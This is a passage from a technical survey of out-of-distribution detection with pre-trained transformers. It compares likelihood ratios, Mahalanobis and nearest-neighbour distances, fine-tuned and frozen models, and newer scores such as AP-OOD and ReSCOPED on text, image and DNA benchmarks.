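The assumption about ordinary language fails on some spam. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only on legitimate text messages, the ratio detected spam with an AUROC of 0.866, while the likelihood reached 0.960. Spammers misspell words on purpose to evade filters, so their messages are unusual under the base model too. On the Enron emails, the ratio did better, with 0.991 against 0.721 for the likelihood. If examples of spam are available, one can fine-tune the second model on them, which turns the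 method into a supervised spam filter. With Llama-7B, this version of the ratio reached at least 0.998 on all three spam collections for which Zhang and colleagues report both scores.

The ratio can also rank inputs the wrong way round. With MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of only 0.130 when the outliers were yes-or-no questions on general subjects. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model answer before computing the ratio. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated 60% of 50 states and answered 30. The ratio for the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.751. But for a model fine-tuned on law, that ratio scored only 0.131 on these questions, while the ratio for the answer alone scored 0.888. Only the ratio for the answer alone stayed above 0.5 in all their tests, and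 a user would have had no obvious way of knowing this beforehand.

### Whether to fine-tune before measuring distance

Up to 2023, researchers usually fine-tuned a transformer on the familiar texts before using it as a detector. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared this practice with using pre-trained RoBERTa without fine-tuning. For each text's representation, they measured the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training texts.

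With newsgroup posts as the in-distribution data, the frozen model's Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of seven out-of-distribution datasets and 0.990 on the other, IMDB. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the scores to between 0.945 and 0.981. When both datasets were film reviews from different sources, the AUROC was 0.996 for the frozen model and 0.893 for the fine-tuned one.

The results were very different when the outliers were news items in categories absent from the training data. The frozen model's Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.550 and its nearest-neighbour distance 0.816. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.877 and 0.925.

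Uppaal and colleagues explain both results by how the representations are arranged. Pre-training gathers all the text from one source into a tight cluster, so text from other sources lies outside it, while new categories from the same source fall inside. The average angle between the centres of the newsgroup classes was 1.5 degrees before fine-tuning and 91 degrees after one pass through the training data. This separation helps to detect a new class, but text from other sources could now fall in the gaps between the classes.

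A frozen representation needs an output layer to classify text, and training only that layer gave at most 61% accuracy, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early. In one of their variants, the AUROC for newsgroup posts against RTE fell from 95.5% after one pass to 91.9% after ten.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) studied the same question in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, using LLaMA, an earlier generation of Llama, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. They measured how far the representation of a text's last token was from those of the familiar texts. For the near-OOD tests, they treated half of the banking request types and half of the travel request types in CLINC150 as familiar, and the rest as outliers. The AUROCs are for the Mahalanobis distance.

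| Model | SST-2 against other sources | Banking requests | Travel requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, frozen | 0.991 | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| 13B, frozen | 0.992 | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| 30B, frozen | 0.994 | 0.895 | 0.926 |
| 65B, frozen | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.980 |

Even the smallest model detected far outliers almost perfectly, so model size made no difference there. Larger models were generally better at detecting near outliers, but the 30B model was no better than the 13B one. Fine-tuning the smallest model improved detection at least as much as using a frozen model nine times larger.

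The type of fine-tuning also mattered. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to generate the name of the class, which is close to what it learned in pre-training. When they replaced its output layer with an ordinary classifier, all the detectors did worse. Even with the better method, LLaMA still made some mistakes, such as classifying the outlier "what is the balance on my bills" as a question about a bank balance.

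Their tests on film reviews overlap with the 2020 benchmark and show how much the choice of detection score affects the results. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.889 with the maximum softmax probability, almost the same as in 2020, and 0.969 with the Mahalanobis distance. The 2020 study therefore probably understated what its transformers could detect. Confidence works particularly poorly for a frozen language model, which has not yet learned to answer with a class name. On newsgroup posts, the frozen LLaMA models had AUROCs between 0.441 and 0.622 with confidence and at least 0.995 with the Mahalanobis distance.

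Liu and colleagues also found that the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, works about as well as the Mahalanobis distance and needs far less data. After fine-tuning on a single newsgroup post per class, the cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.991, whereas the Mahalanobis distance was no better than guessing because one example per class is too few to estimate a covariance. They attribute the cosine distance's performance to the way LLaMA spreads its representations over many directions. The average cosine similarity between two sentences from CLINC150 was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa, whose vectors nearly all point the same way. This spread may help on difficult outliers, but it is not essential, since the cosine distance with frozen RoBERTa still reached an AUROC of 0.998 on newsgroup posts.

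### Looking at single tokens instead of their average

Systems that write summaries or translations have no classes, and unfamiliar input can make them produce nonsense. Ren and colleagues reported in 2023 that a summarizer trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Their detector averaged the representations of a text's tokens and measured the Mahalanobis distance of the average. Such output is a form of hallucination, which Liu, Pourreza and colleagues treat as an OOD problem in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026).

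*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber et al., 2026) points out that averaging a text's token embeddings can hide what is unusual about it. Suppose every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every outlier has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No outlier token is near a familiar one, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0).

Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with several weighted ones. For each learned vector $w_j$, it weights the tokens $z_1,\dots,z_n$ by how well they match that vector:

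$$\bar z_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_{ij}z_i,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta\,w_j^\top z_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{\beta\,w_j^\top z_k}}.$$

It then compares the result with $\mu_j$, the same kind of average over all tokens in the training texts. Up to a constant, the score is

$$S(x)=\sum_{j}\big(w_j^\top\bar z_j-w_j^\top\mu_j\big)^2.$$

In the example, with $w=(1,1)$ and a large $\beta$, nearly all the weight in a familiar text goes to the token near (1, 1), so $w^\top\bar z$ is about 2. Both tokens of an outlier match $w$ equally badly, and $w^\top\bar z$ is about 0. With $\beta=0$, all tokens get the same weight, and the score can then reproduce the Mahalanobis distance of the plain average if there are as many vectors as dimensions. Training adjusts the vectors to make the distances of familiar texts small, with a penalty that keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero. The transformer stays frozen.

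Hofmann and colleagues tested this on PEGASUS, a pre-trained transformer fine-tuned to summarize BBC news. The table gives the FPR95, the percentage of outliers that are classified as familiar when the threshold keeps 95% of the familiar texts. Deep SVDD, the strongest earlier method on average, trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point.

| Outliers | Mahalanobis distance | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
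|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2 | 74.2 | 12.9 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 64.0 | 36.1 | 5.8 |
| Reddit posts | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 39.7 | 27.8 | 4.7 |

Nearly all the improvement was on news from other publishers, the outliers closest to the training data. The summarizer's likelihood for its own output was a weak detector, with a mean AUROC of 63.8% and only 41.7% on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

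Hofmann and colleagues did not train AP-OOD on outliers in this test, but they used a separate set of outliers to choose $\beta$ and the number of vectors. A user with no outliers would have to choose these settings some other way.

The gain was much smaller on translation from English to French, where the mean FPR95 fell from 77.1% to 70.4%. The best earlier method by this measure used the likelihood of the model's output. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that likelihood works better for translation than for summarization because a sentence has few good translations, while an article has many good summaries, so a summary can be improbable even when the article is familiar. The translation model was a transformer trained from scratch on one translation data set, and its weaker representations may partly explain why every method did badly. But the task and the outliers also changed, so the experiment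 cannot show how much the lack of pre-training mattered.

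## Tests of pre-trained transformers on images and genomes

The text experiments mostly changed a network's architecture and its pre-training at the same time, so they could not show which of the two makes a good detector. In 2021 Fort and colleagues studied this question with image models, which come in more varieties. Their main test used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as near-OOD outliers. The best earlier detector, which combined a classifier with a flow, had an AUROC of about 85% on this pair.

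### A Vision Transformer on CIFAR images

Fort and colleagues took ViTs pre-trained to classify ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned all their weights on CIFAR-100, without any examples of outliers. They then scored test images with the class-based Mahalanobis distance and with the maximum softmax probability. For comparison, they did the same with BiT, a large convolutional network; MLP-Mixer, which cuts an image into patches as a ViT does but uses fully connected layers in place of attention; and a ViT pre-trained without labels by the DINO method.

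| Pre-trained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B_16 | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| Hybrid of ResNet-50 and ViT-B_16 | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |
| MLP-Mixer-B_16 | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| BiT, smaller | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT, larger | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| ViT-B_16 with DINO | 88.95% | 88.78% | 81.25% |
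| ViT-B_16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.71% | 93.05% | 88.82% |

The hybrid, which runs a convolutional network before the transformer, beat the previous best result by 11 points, and by 7 points even when scored by its plain confidence. With the two data sets swapped, the hybrid's AUROC was 98.5%.

Fort and colleagues also tried the task by eye. A program showed them 20 images at a time from the two test sets, and they clicked on the ones from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Over 3,780 images, their average AUROC was 95.9%, almost the same as the hybrid's.

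The two figures are not directly comparable. A click is a yes-or-no answer, and the AUROC of such answers is the average of the share of outliers caught and the share of familiar images left unflagged. When the hybrid caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it also flagged 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 images, so the same average was only 88%. People were therefore still better at deciding which images were outliers, though they had the easier task of remembering ten classes instead of a hundred.

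Some of the detector's errors come from the data. The CIFAR-10 images with the smallest distances from the familiar classes included a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer, though neither animal belongs in CIFAR-10. Cars and trucks that resemble the buses and streetcars of CIFAR-100 had the next smallest distances. Among the SVHN house numbers, wiggly digits that look like worms, a CIFAR-100 class, had the smallest distances.

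### Architecture, labels and pre-training data

Pre-training on ImageNet-21k was not enough by itself, since the smaller BiT had it and still fell short of the earlier best. Attention was not necessary, because MLP-Mixer has none and came within a quarter of a point of ViT-B_16. Accuracy doesn't explain the differences either, as the larger BiT classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than ViT-B_16 but had an AUROC five points lower.

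Fort and colleagues conclude that BiT benefits less from pre-training than ViT and MLP-Mixer do. Showing this would require also testing each architecture without pre-training, which they did not do. BiT may have gained just as much from a lower starting point.

The DINO network still beat the previous best result, so a transformer can detect these outliers without labels in pre-training. The ViT whose fine-tuning they stopped early had about the same accuracy as the DINO network but an AUROC four points higher, which they attribute to the pre-training labels. The amount of pre-training data may also have differed. They describe the DINO network as pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, but Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, list DINO's ViT-B among the models pre-trained on the much smaller ImageNet-1k. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and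 Out-of-Distribution Detection* raises a further objection, which is that the pre-training images overlap with the test classes, and none of these controls can separate a better representation from memory of those images.

Later studies supply some of the missing controls. In *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) compared 296 ViTs with the same basic size and nearly the same architecture but different pre-training. All were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Some had been trained only on that dataset, some had first been trained on ImageNet-21k, and some had started from CLIP. The outliers came from NINCO, a hand-checked set of photographs of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, many of them similar to those classes. The measure was again FPR95, the share of outliers missed.

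With ImageNet-21k pre-training and the Mahalanobis distance, the best models had an FPR95 below 30%. All models with CLIP pre-training or with ImageNet-1k alone stayed above 40%, whatever the score. For the CLIP models, the distance-based scores commonly missed over 90% of the outliers. So pre-training matters when the architecture stays the same, but it has to suit the score. The CLIP models were pre-trained on far more images than ImageNet-21k contains, yet they often did little better than models without extra pre-training.

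The distance score was also sensitive to the learning rate used in fine-tuning. Müller and Hein tested it on simple synthetic images, such as noise, that any detector should reject. For most of the ImageNet-21k models, fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.01 gave an FPR95 near zero on these images. With a rate of 0.03, the FPR95 was never below 30%, although accuracy hardly changed. A score based on the largest logit did not have this problem but was worse on NINCO, with an FPR95 of 45% to 60%.

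*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of architectures. Its outliers are 655 mislabelled ImageNet validation images that show none of the 1,000 classes, such as an image of a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, have almost the same number of parameters, and both learned the labels of ImageNet-21k before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. With the best of 21 scores for each, their FPR95 was 69.2% and 69.0%, respectively. Swin-B, a transformer of similar size with the same kind of pre-training, had 73.3%. BiT's weakness in 2021 therefore does not reflect a general weakness of convolution, though convolution may still have mattered on CIFAR.

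Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, show that detection performance can vary with the training method even when the architecture and data stay fixed. They compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, using 21 scores and eight sets of outliers. Mean AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard training method, and then declined slightly. The match between training method and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. A comparison that uses two scores, as the 2021 study did, may therefore partly reflect which networks suit those scores.

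### Bacterial genomes

Fort and colleagues repeated their test on the DNA benchmark that Ren and colleagues had introduced alongside the likelihood ratio. The problem is practical here because 60% to 80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from unknown classes of bacteria. The familiar data are sequences of 250 letters from ten classes discovered before 2011. The validation outliers come from 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and the test outliers come from another 60 discovered after 2016.

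Their network was a small BERT with six layers. They first trained it to fill in the 15% of letters masked in each sequence, which it did with 48% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing among four letters. They then trained it to sort sequences into the ten familiar classes.

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 85.9% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
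| Pre-trained BERT | 89.8% | 77.5% | 73.5% |

The best published result for a classifier's confidence on this benchmark had been 66%, about 11 points lower. The BERT was still far from reliable, because it had to flag 68% of the familiar sequences to catch 95% of the outliers. Its AUROC was higher for bacteria that are genetically farther from the familiar classes, as one would expect of a useful detector. For the convolutional network with the same Mahalanobis score, genetic distance explained none of the variation in AUROC.

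The BERT was pre-trained on the unlabelled training sequences and the validation set, rather than on a large general collection as the image models were. The validation set includes the 60 intermediate classes, so the BERT had seen unfamiliar bacteria, though without labels and not the ones in the test. The convolutional network had no such pre-training, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the transformer and how much from the extra sequences.

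### A few examples of each outlier class

Fort and colleagues propose few-shot outlier exposure for cases where a user already has a few outliers and wants to recognise more of the same kind. Unlike the outlier exposure of Hendrycks and colleagues, it does not aim to detect other kinds.

The method leaves the transformer unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its representations. Suppose there are $K$ familiar classes and $O$ outlier classes. The user first computes the representation of every familiar training image and of the few known outliers. Because the outliers are so few, the training repeats each of them

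$$\Gamma=\frac{N_{\text{in}}}{N_{\text{out}}}\cdot\frac{O}{K}$$

times, where $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of familiar images and known outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, $\Gamma=(50{,}000/10)\times(10/100)=500$. Each outlier image then counts as much as all 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class. The classifier learns to distinguish all $K+O$ classes, and the anomaly score of a new image is the total probability it gives to the outlier classes:

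$$S(x)=\sum_{c=K+1}^{K+O}p(y=c\mid x).$$

For ViTs the classifier is linear. For DNA it has one hidden layer. The image results for the hybrid ViT, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, were:

| Images per outlier class | AUROC, ViT not fine-tuned | AUROC, ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.73% | 98.70% |
| 2 | 92.94% | 99.02% |
| 10 | 95.73% | 99.46% |
| 100 | 97.70% | 99.67% |

Ten images, one from each outlier class, raised the AUROC of the fine-tuned network from 96.2% to 98.7%. Fort and colleagues attribute this to the network's tightly clustered representations. If all pictures of trucks lie close together, one example is enough to mark the region. The names of the outlier classes then hardly matter, and treating all known outliers as a single extra class worked about as well as using their separate labels. On DNA, one sequence from each of the 60 test classes raised the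 AUROC from about 77% to 84%, and a hundred from each raised it to 88%.

All these tests use outliers from the same classes as the examples. They measure how quickly a detector can learn a known kind of outlier and don't show how it would treat a kind absent from the examples.

### Using only the names of the outliers

CLIP makes it possible to do without example images. It has one network that turns an image into a vector $v(x)$ and another that turns a piece of text into a vector of the same size, and its training made the vectors of matching images and captions similar. Fort and colleagues gave it two lists of names, those of the familiar classes and those of the outlier classes. For each name $i$ with text vector $t_i$, they computed a similarity and applied the softmax to all of them together:

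$$z_i=t_i\cdot v(x),\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad S(x)=\sum_{i\in\text{out}}p_i.$$

Suppose a photograph of a truck has a similarity of 4 to "pickup truck", a familiar CIFAR-100 class, and 2 to "bus", and the other familiar names contribute nothing. With only the familiar names, CLIP gives "pickup truck" a probability of $e^4/(e^4+e^2)\approx0.88$, so the image is treated as familiar. If the list of outliers contains "truck", with a similarity of 5, that name gets a probability of about 0.71, and the image is treated as an outlier.

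With only the CIFAR-100 names, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images was 69.5%. Adding the CIFAR-10 names raised it to 94.7% (the paper's introduction gives 94.8%), without training CLIP on either data set. For house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

Fort and colleagues suggest the method for users who have no pictures of the outliers but know their names. That is a strong condition, because an input that someone can name in advance is not really unforeseen. They also tried substitute names that require no knowledge of the outliers, made by putting "the opposite of" before each familiar name. The AUROC was 61.4%, lower than with no outlier names.

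Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much the right outlier names help. They applied the same kind of score to their 655 mislabelled ImageNet images, using eight models that, like CLIP, learned from images and text, and changed only the list of outlier names.

| Outlier names | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words far in meaning from the familiar classes | 74.6% |
| 500 likely outliers suggested by a language model | 70.2% |
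| About 19,600 close relatives of the familiar classes, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The 522 true names | 13.8% |

Asking a language model to guess 20 close relatives of each class helped much more than collecting distant words, but a 45-point gap to the true names remained. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' representations are good enough and that the missing part is the vocabulary. The true list may make the representations look slightly better than they are, because it not only contains the right names but also leaves out thousands of wrong ones that a familiar image might match.

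### Frozen models at the scale of ImageNet

*ViM* (2022) pointed out that the 2021 study had used only two scores and only CIFAR images, which are tiny. With ImageNet-1k as the familiar data and more scores, a ViT was again much better than BiT on most sets of outliers, but less competitive on photographs of textures. The paper suggests this is because a ViT responds strongly to local patches, and a patch of texture can resemble part of a familiar object.

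In the 2021 study, fine-tuning seemed essential. A plot of the representations showed that the pre-trained ViT already separated the CIFAR-100 classes but did not place outliers clearly farther away. Müller and Hein likewise found that fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k improved all their ImageNet-21k models on NINCO.

DINOv2 is a newer family of ViTs, pre-trained on 142 million images without labels. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with CLIP and several other frozen models of the same size. DINOv2, scored by the distance to the nearest training images, had a mean FPR95 of 29.3% on four common sets of outliers, compared with 54.2% for a CLIP-type model. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k made DINOv2 worse on three of the four sets.

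Zhao and colleagues also report a surprisingly low mean FPR95 of 8.9% for frozen DINOv2 on NINCO and ImageNet-O, two sets chosen to be difficult. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 17% and 18% on the same sets for a larger, fine-tuned transformer with the best of 21 scores, so the two groups probably ran the test differently.

A more careful fine-tuning method did help. Zhao and colleagues sorted the 1,000 classes into groups of similar ones and gave each group its own copy of the transformer's last block, which learned to distinguish the classes in that group from each other and from the rest. Together with a modified way of blending training images, this lowered the mean FPR95 on the four common sets from 29.3% to 17.0%.

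The benchmark of Cappio Borlino and colleagues shows where ordinary fine-tuning is still worth the effort. In one group of tests, they split the classes of a single collection in half, so that familiar images and outliers differed in meaning but not in style. The collections covered textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and everyday objects. In another group, the reference and test images also differed in style, for example photographs and clip art. The last test compared ImageNet-1k with images from other collections. The table gives AUROCs for DINOv2, including a version that averages the weights of the frozen and fine-tuned networks.

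| Test | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, same style | 0.798 | 0.886 | 0.891 |
| New classes, different style | 0.713 | 0.748 | 0.786 |
| ImageNet-1k against other collections | 0.925 | 0.904 | – |

Fine-tuning clearly helps when a user must tell fine categories apart in one kind of image, such as one car model from another. When the style changes, the benefit is doubtful. AUROC improved, but FPR95 worsened from 80.8% to 83.2% because fine-tuning moved some new classes close to the familiar ones. The best result in the style-change tests, 0.817, came from frozen CLIP with only the names of the familiar classes, since a name is the same for a photograph and a drawing. But the names helped CLIP much less on textures and car models.

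All these scores use the end of the network's computation. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, also use the path to it. At each layer $l$ they subtract the average representation of the image's apparent class, which leaves a remainder $r_l$. A small network learns from familiar images to predict each remainder from the one before, and the additional score is the total error of these predictions:

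$$D(x)=\sum_{l}\sum_{d}\frac{\big(r_{l+1,d}-\hat r_{l+1,d}\big)^2}{\hat\sigma_{l,d}^2},$$

where $d$ runs over the components of the representation and $\hat\sigma_{l,d}^2$ is the usual squared error for familiar images. They add the part of $D$ that a final-layer score cannot predict to that score, with a fixed weight of 0.3. Across 38 frozen networks and four benchmarks, this lowered the FPR95 of a Mahalanobis score in 131 of 152 cases, by 4.3 points on average. The exceptions were all on ImageNet, where near outliers gained least.

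Those near outliers remain difficult for the largest models too. More than half of the 655 mislabelled images of Rozumnyi and colleagues show a close relative of the class on their label, such as another breed or species, and all of them had passed a human check when ImageNet's creators collected them. Among frozen networks scored without any outlier names, DINOv3 did best on these images, with an FPR95 of 64.4%. It has 6.7 billion parameters and a newly trained output layer, and is a successor of DINOv2, whose larger versions Barkley and colleagues found to be better at detecting outliers. EVA02, a fine-tuned transformer with about a twentieth as many parameters, had an FPR95 of 65.0% and a higher AUROC (84.2% against 81.0%). The same EVA02 missed only 1.2% of a set of plant photographs and 16.9% of NINCO.

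## Comparisons on the same data, and what explains the gap

Most tests of pre-trained transformers as detectors compare them with other classifiers. In May 2026, Barkley and colleagues compared the transformers with deep generative models on the same pairs of data sets. Their best detector uses the label-free Mahalanobis distance between representations from DINOv3 ViT-L, a frozen transformer pre-trained on unlabeled images. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

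| Detector | SVHN as outliers | CIFAR-100 as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a diffusion model | 0.091 | 0.521 |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.548 |
| Density of states | 0.955 | 0.571 |
| Masking and restoring with a diffusion model | 0.992 | 0.604 |
| Energy-based model | 0.910 | 0.830 |
| Mahalanobis distance, DINOv3 ViT-L | 0.983 | 0.970 |

The masking method hides parts of an image, lets a diffusion model fill them in, and measures how different the result looks from the original. An energy-based model learns a density without the constant that would make the total probability 1.

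On SVHN, the transformer has little or no advantage over the better generative detectors. House numbers differ from photographs in texture and complexity, and a corrected score can detect this difference. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 photographs have much the same texture and differ mainly in what they depict. Ten of the eleven generative detectors compared scored between 0.477 and 0.615 on CIFAR-100, and only the energy-based model scored clearly higher.

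Barkley and colleagues ran only the detectors that use transformers and took the other figures from earlier papers, so the generative models differ in kind, size and training. Some of these figures disagree with other measurements. The comparison lists an AUROC of 0.064 on SVHN for the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, against 0.912 in its original version, and density of states reached only 0.802 when Bomatter and colleagues re-tested it on a continuous flow. A difference of 0.1 between two generative detectors on SVHN is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The gap on CIFAR-100 is much larger and appears for nearly every generative method.

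### Larger frozen transformers

Barkley and colleagues repeated the test with several generations and sizes of DINO. The table gives AUROCs for the label-free Mahalanobis distance. The last two columns use ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, as the familiar data and two collections of near-OOD photographs as the outliers.

| Frozen transformer | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
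|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B | 0.761 | 0.895 | – | – |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.829 | 0.952 | – | – |
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Larger DINOv3 models are much better at detecting near outliers but worse on SVHN. There, AUROC falls from 0.997 to 0.983, which means the share of pairs that the detector ranks wrongly rises from 0.3% to 1.7%. The older DINOv2 ViT-B beats DINOv3 ViT-B on CIFAR-100, but does worse than the typicality test on SVHN.

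To find out whether a detector more flexible than a single Gaussian would do better, Barkley and colleagues built ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the familiar representations. If $s(z)$ is that model's estimate of the gradient of the log-density, ReSCOPED computes

$$T(z)=\frac{\|s(z)\|^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla s(z)}$$

and flags inputs whose value of $T$ is rare among familiar ones. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $s(z)=-z$ and $T(z)=\|z\|^2/d$. Draws in the thin shell have values near 1, while the centre has a value of 0. ReSCOPED is therefore a kind of typicality test, but it looks at the shape of the density around a single input.

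On ImageNet-200, the Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC was 0.093 higher than ReSCOPED's with DINOv3 ViT-S and 0.037 lower with ViT-B. With ViT-L, the two differed by 0.005. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as representations improve. For CIFAR-10, the familiar representations spread out more as the model grew, but the CIFAR-100 outliers moved outwards even further. The gap between detectors therefore did not shrink as a result of the familiar data becoming more Gaussian.

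However, the detectors do not score similarly with every good representation. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DINOv2 ViT-B reached 0.829 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.698 with ReSCOPED. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) reports 0.978 with DINOv2 of the same size, using the distance to the nearest training images. Unless a difference in image preparation explains the higher score, the DINOv2 representation separates SVHN's house numbers from CIFAR-10's photographs, and the other two detectors largely miss this separation.

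Results on text follow a similar pattern. Barkley and colleagues averaged the token representations of Qwen3 language models and tested them on CLINC150 requests and on SST film reviews against text from other sources.

| Frozen model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
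| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

Scale helps in detecting the unfamiliar requests in CLINC150, which are near outliers. On the film reviews, BERT with the Mahalanobis distance did better than any Qwen3 model, so detecting the far outliers in this test did not require a modern language model. Liu and colleagues had found the same difference between near and far outliers with LLaMA.

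Frozen models also come close to fine-tuned ones on a pair of datasets where fine-tuning once seemed essential. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, ReSCOPED on DINOv3 ViT-L reached 94.3% without labels. The best transformer that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled CIFAR-100 images reached 96.2%.

### Three differences at once

A frozen DINOv3 differs from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 in three ways: it has learned from about 1.7 billion images from outside CIFAR-10, its detector measures unfamiliarity in a representation rather than in pixels, and it is a transformer. The headline comparison changes all three at once, so it cannot show which of them produces DINOv3's advantage.

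The next table sorts the available results by these three differences. Each cell gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and then against CIFAR-100.

| Score computed on | Large outside data | Transformer | Other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | Missing | Diffusion likelihood: 0.091, 0.521 |
| Pixels | Yes | Missing | Glow trained against web pictures: 0.955, 0.849 |
| Representations | No | Missing | Likelihood on ResNet-18: 0.933, 0.865 |
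| Representations | Yes | Likelihood on DINOv2: 0.868, 0.964; Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3 ViT-L: 0.983, 0.970 | Likelihood on ResNet-50: 0.762, 0.770 |

Three of the four transformer cells are empty, so evidence about the architecture has to come from other data sets. The Glow result is also a special case, because Schirrmeister and colleagues used the outside pictures as examples of outliers and not for pre-training.

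### Moving the likelihood from pixels to representations

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* provides the cleanest evidence on the choice of space. Its encoder is a ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier trained only on the in-distribution images and their labels. A diffusion model learned the distribution of the classifier's representations, and a continuous flow derived from the diffusion model was used to compute the likelihood of each representation. The detector uses neither a transformer nor outside data, yet its AUROC is 0.933 on SVHN and 0.865 on CIFAR-100.

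That is a gain of 0.842 on SVHN and 0.344 on CIFAR-100 over the diffusion likelihood of pixels. The full gap between the pixel likelihood and DINOv3 ViT-L is 0.892 on SVHN and 0.449 on CIFAR-100, so this change accounts for most of the gap on SVHN and about three quarters of it on CIFAR-100. These shares are rough because they depend on the order of the changes. The ResNet-18 was also trained with class labels, which the pixel model did not use and which favor features that distinguish objects. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) likewise reports strong detection with a flow fitted to the features of a trained image classifier.

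The likelihood seems to contribute little. On the same ResNet-18 representations, the distance to the nearest neighbours scored 0.927 on SVHN and 0.897 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200, the likelihood was barely better than chance on near outliers, with an AUROC of 0.522, while nearest neighbours reached 0.816 and a Gaussian that ignored correlations reached 0.709. The paper suggests that the diffusion model may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to capture 200 classes.

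Lu and colleagues provide a different kind of control, because they computed a density over pixels from DINOv2 itself. On ImageNet photographs, DINOv2, I-JEPA and a diffusion model all tended to rank simple images as higher in density, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.66 between density and JPEG simplicity. DINOv2's representations are among the best available for detecting outliers, but the pixel density computed from the same weights still had this bias, so good pre-training does not remove it. However, Lu and colleagues did not test this density on outliers from another data set, and DINOv2 did not clearly show the bias on CIFAR-10.

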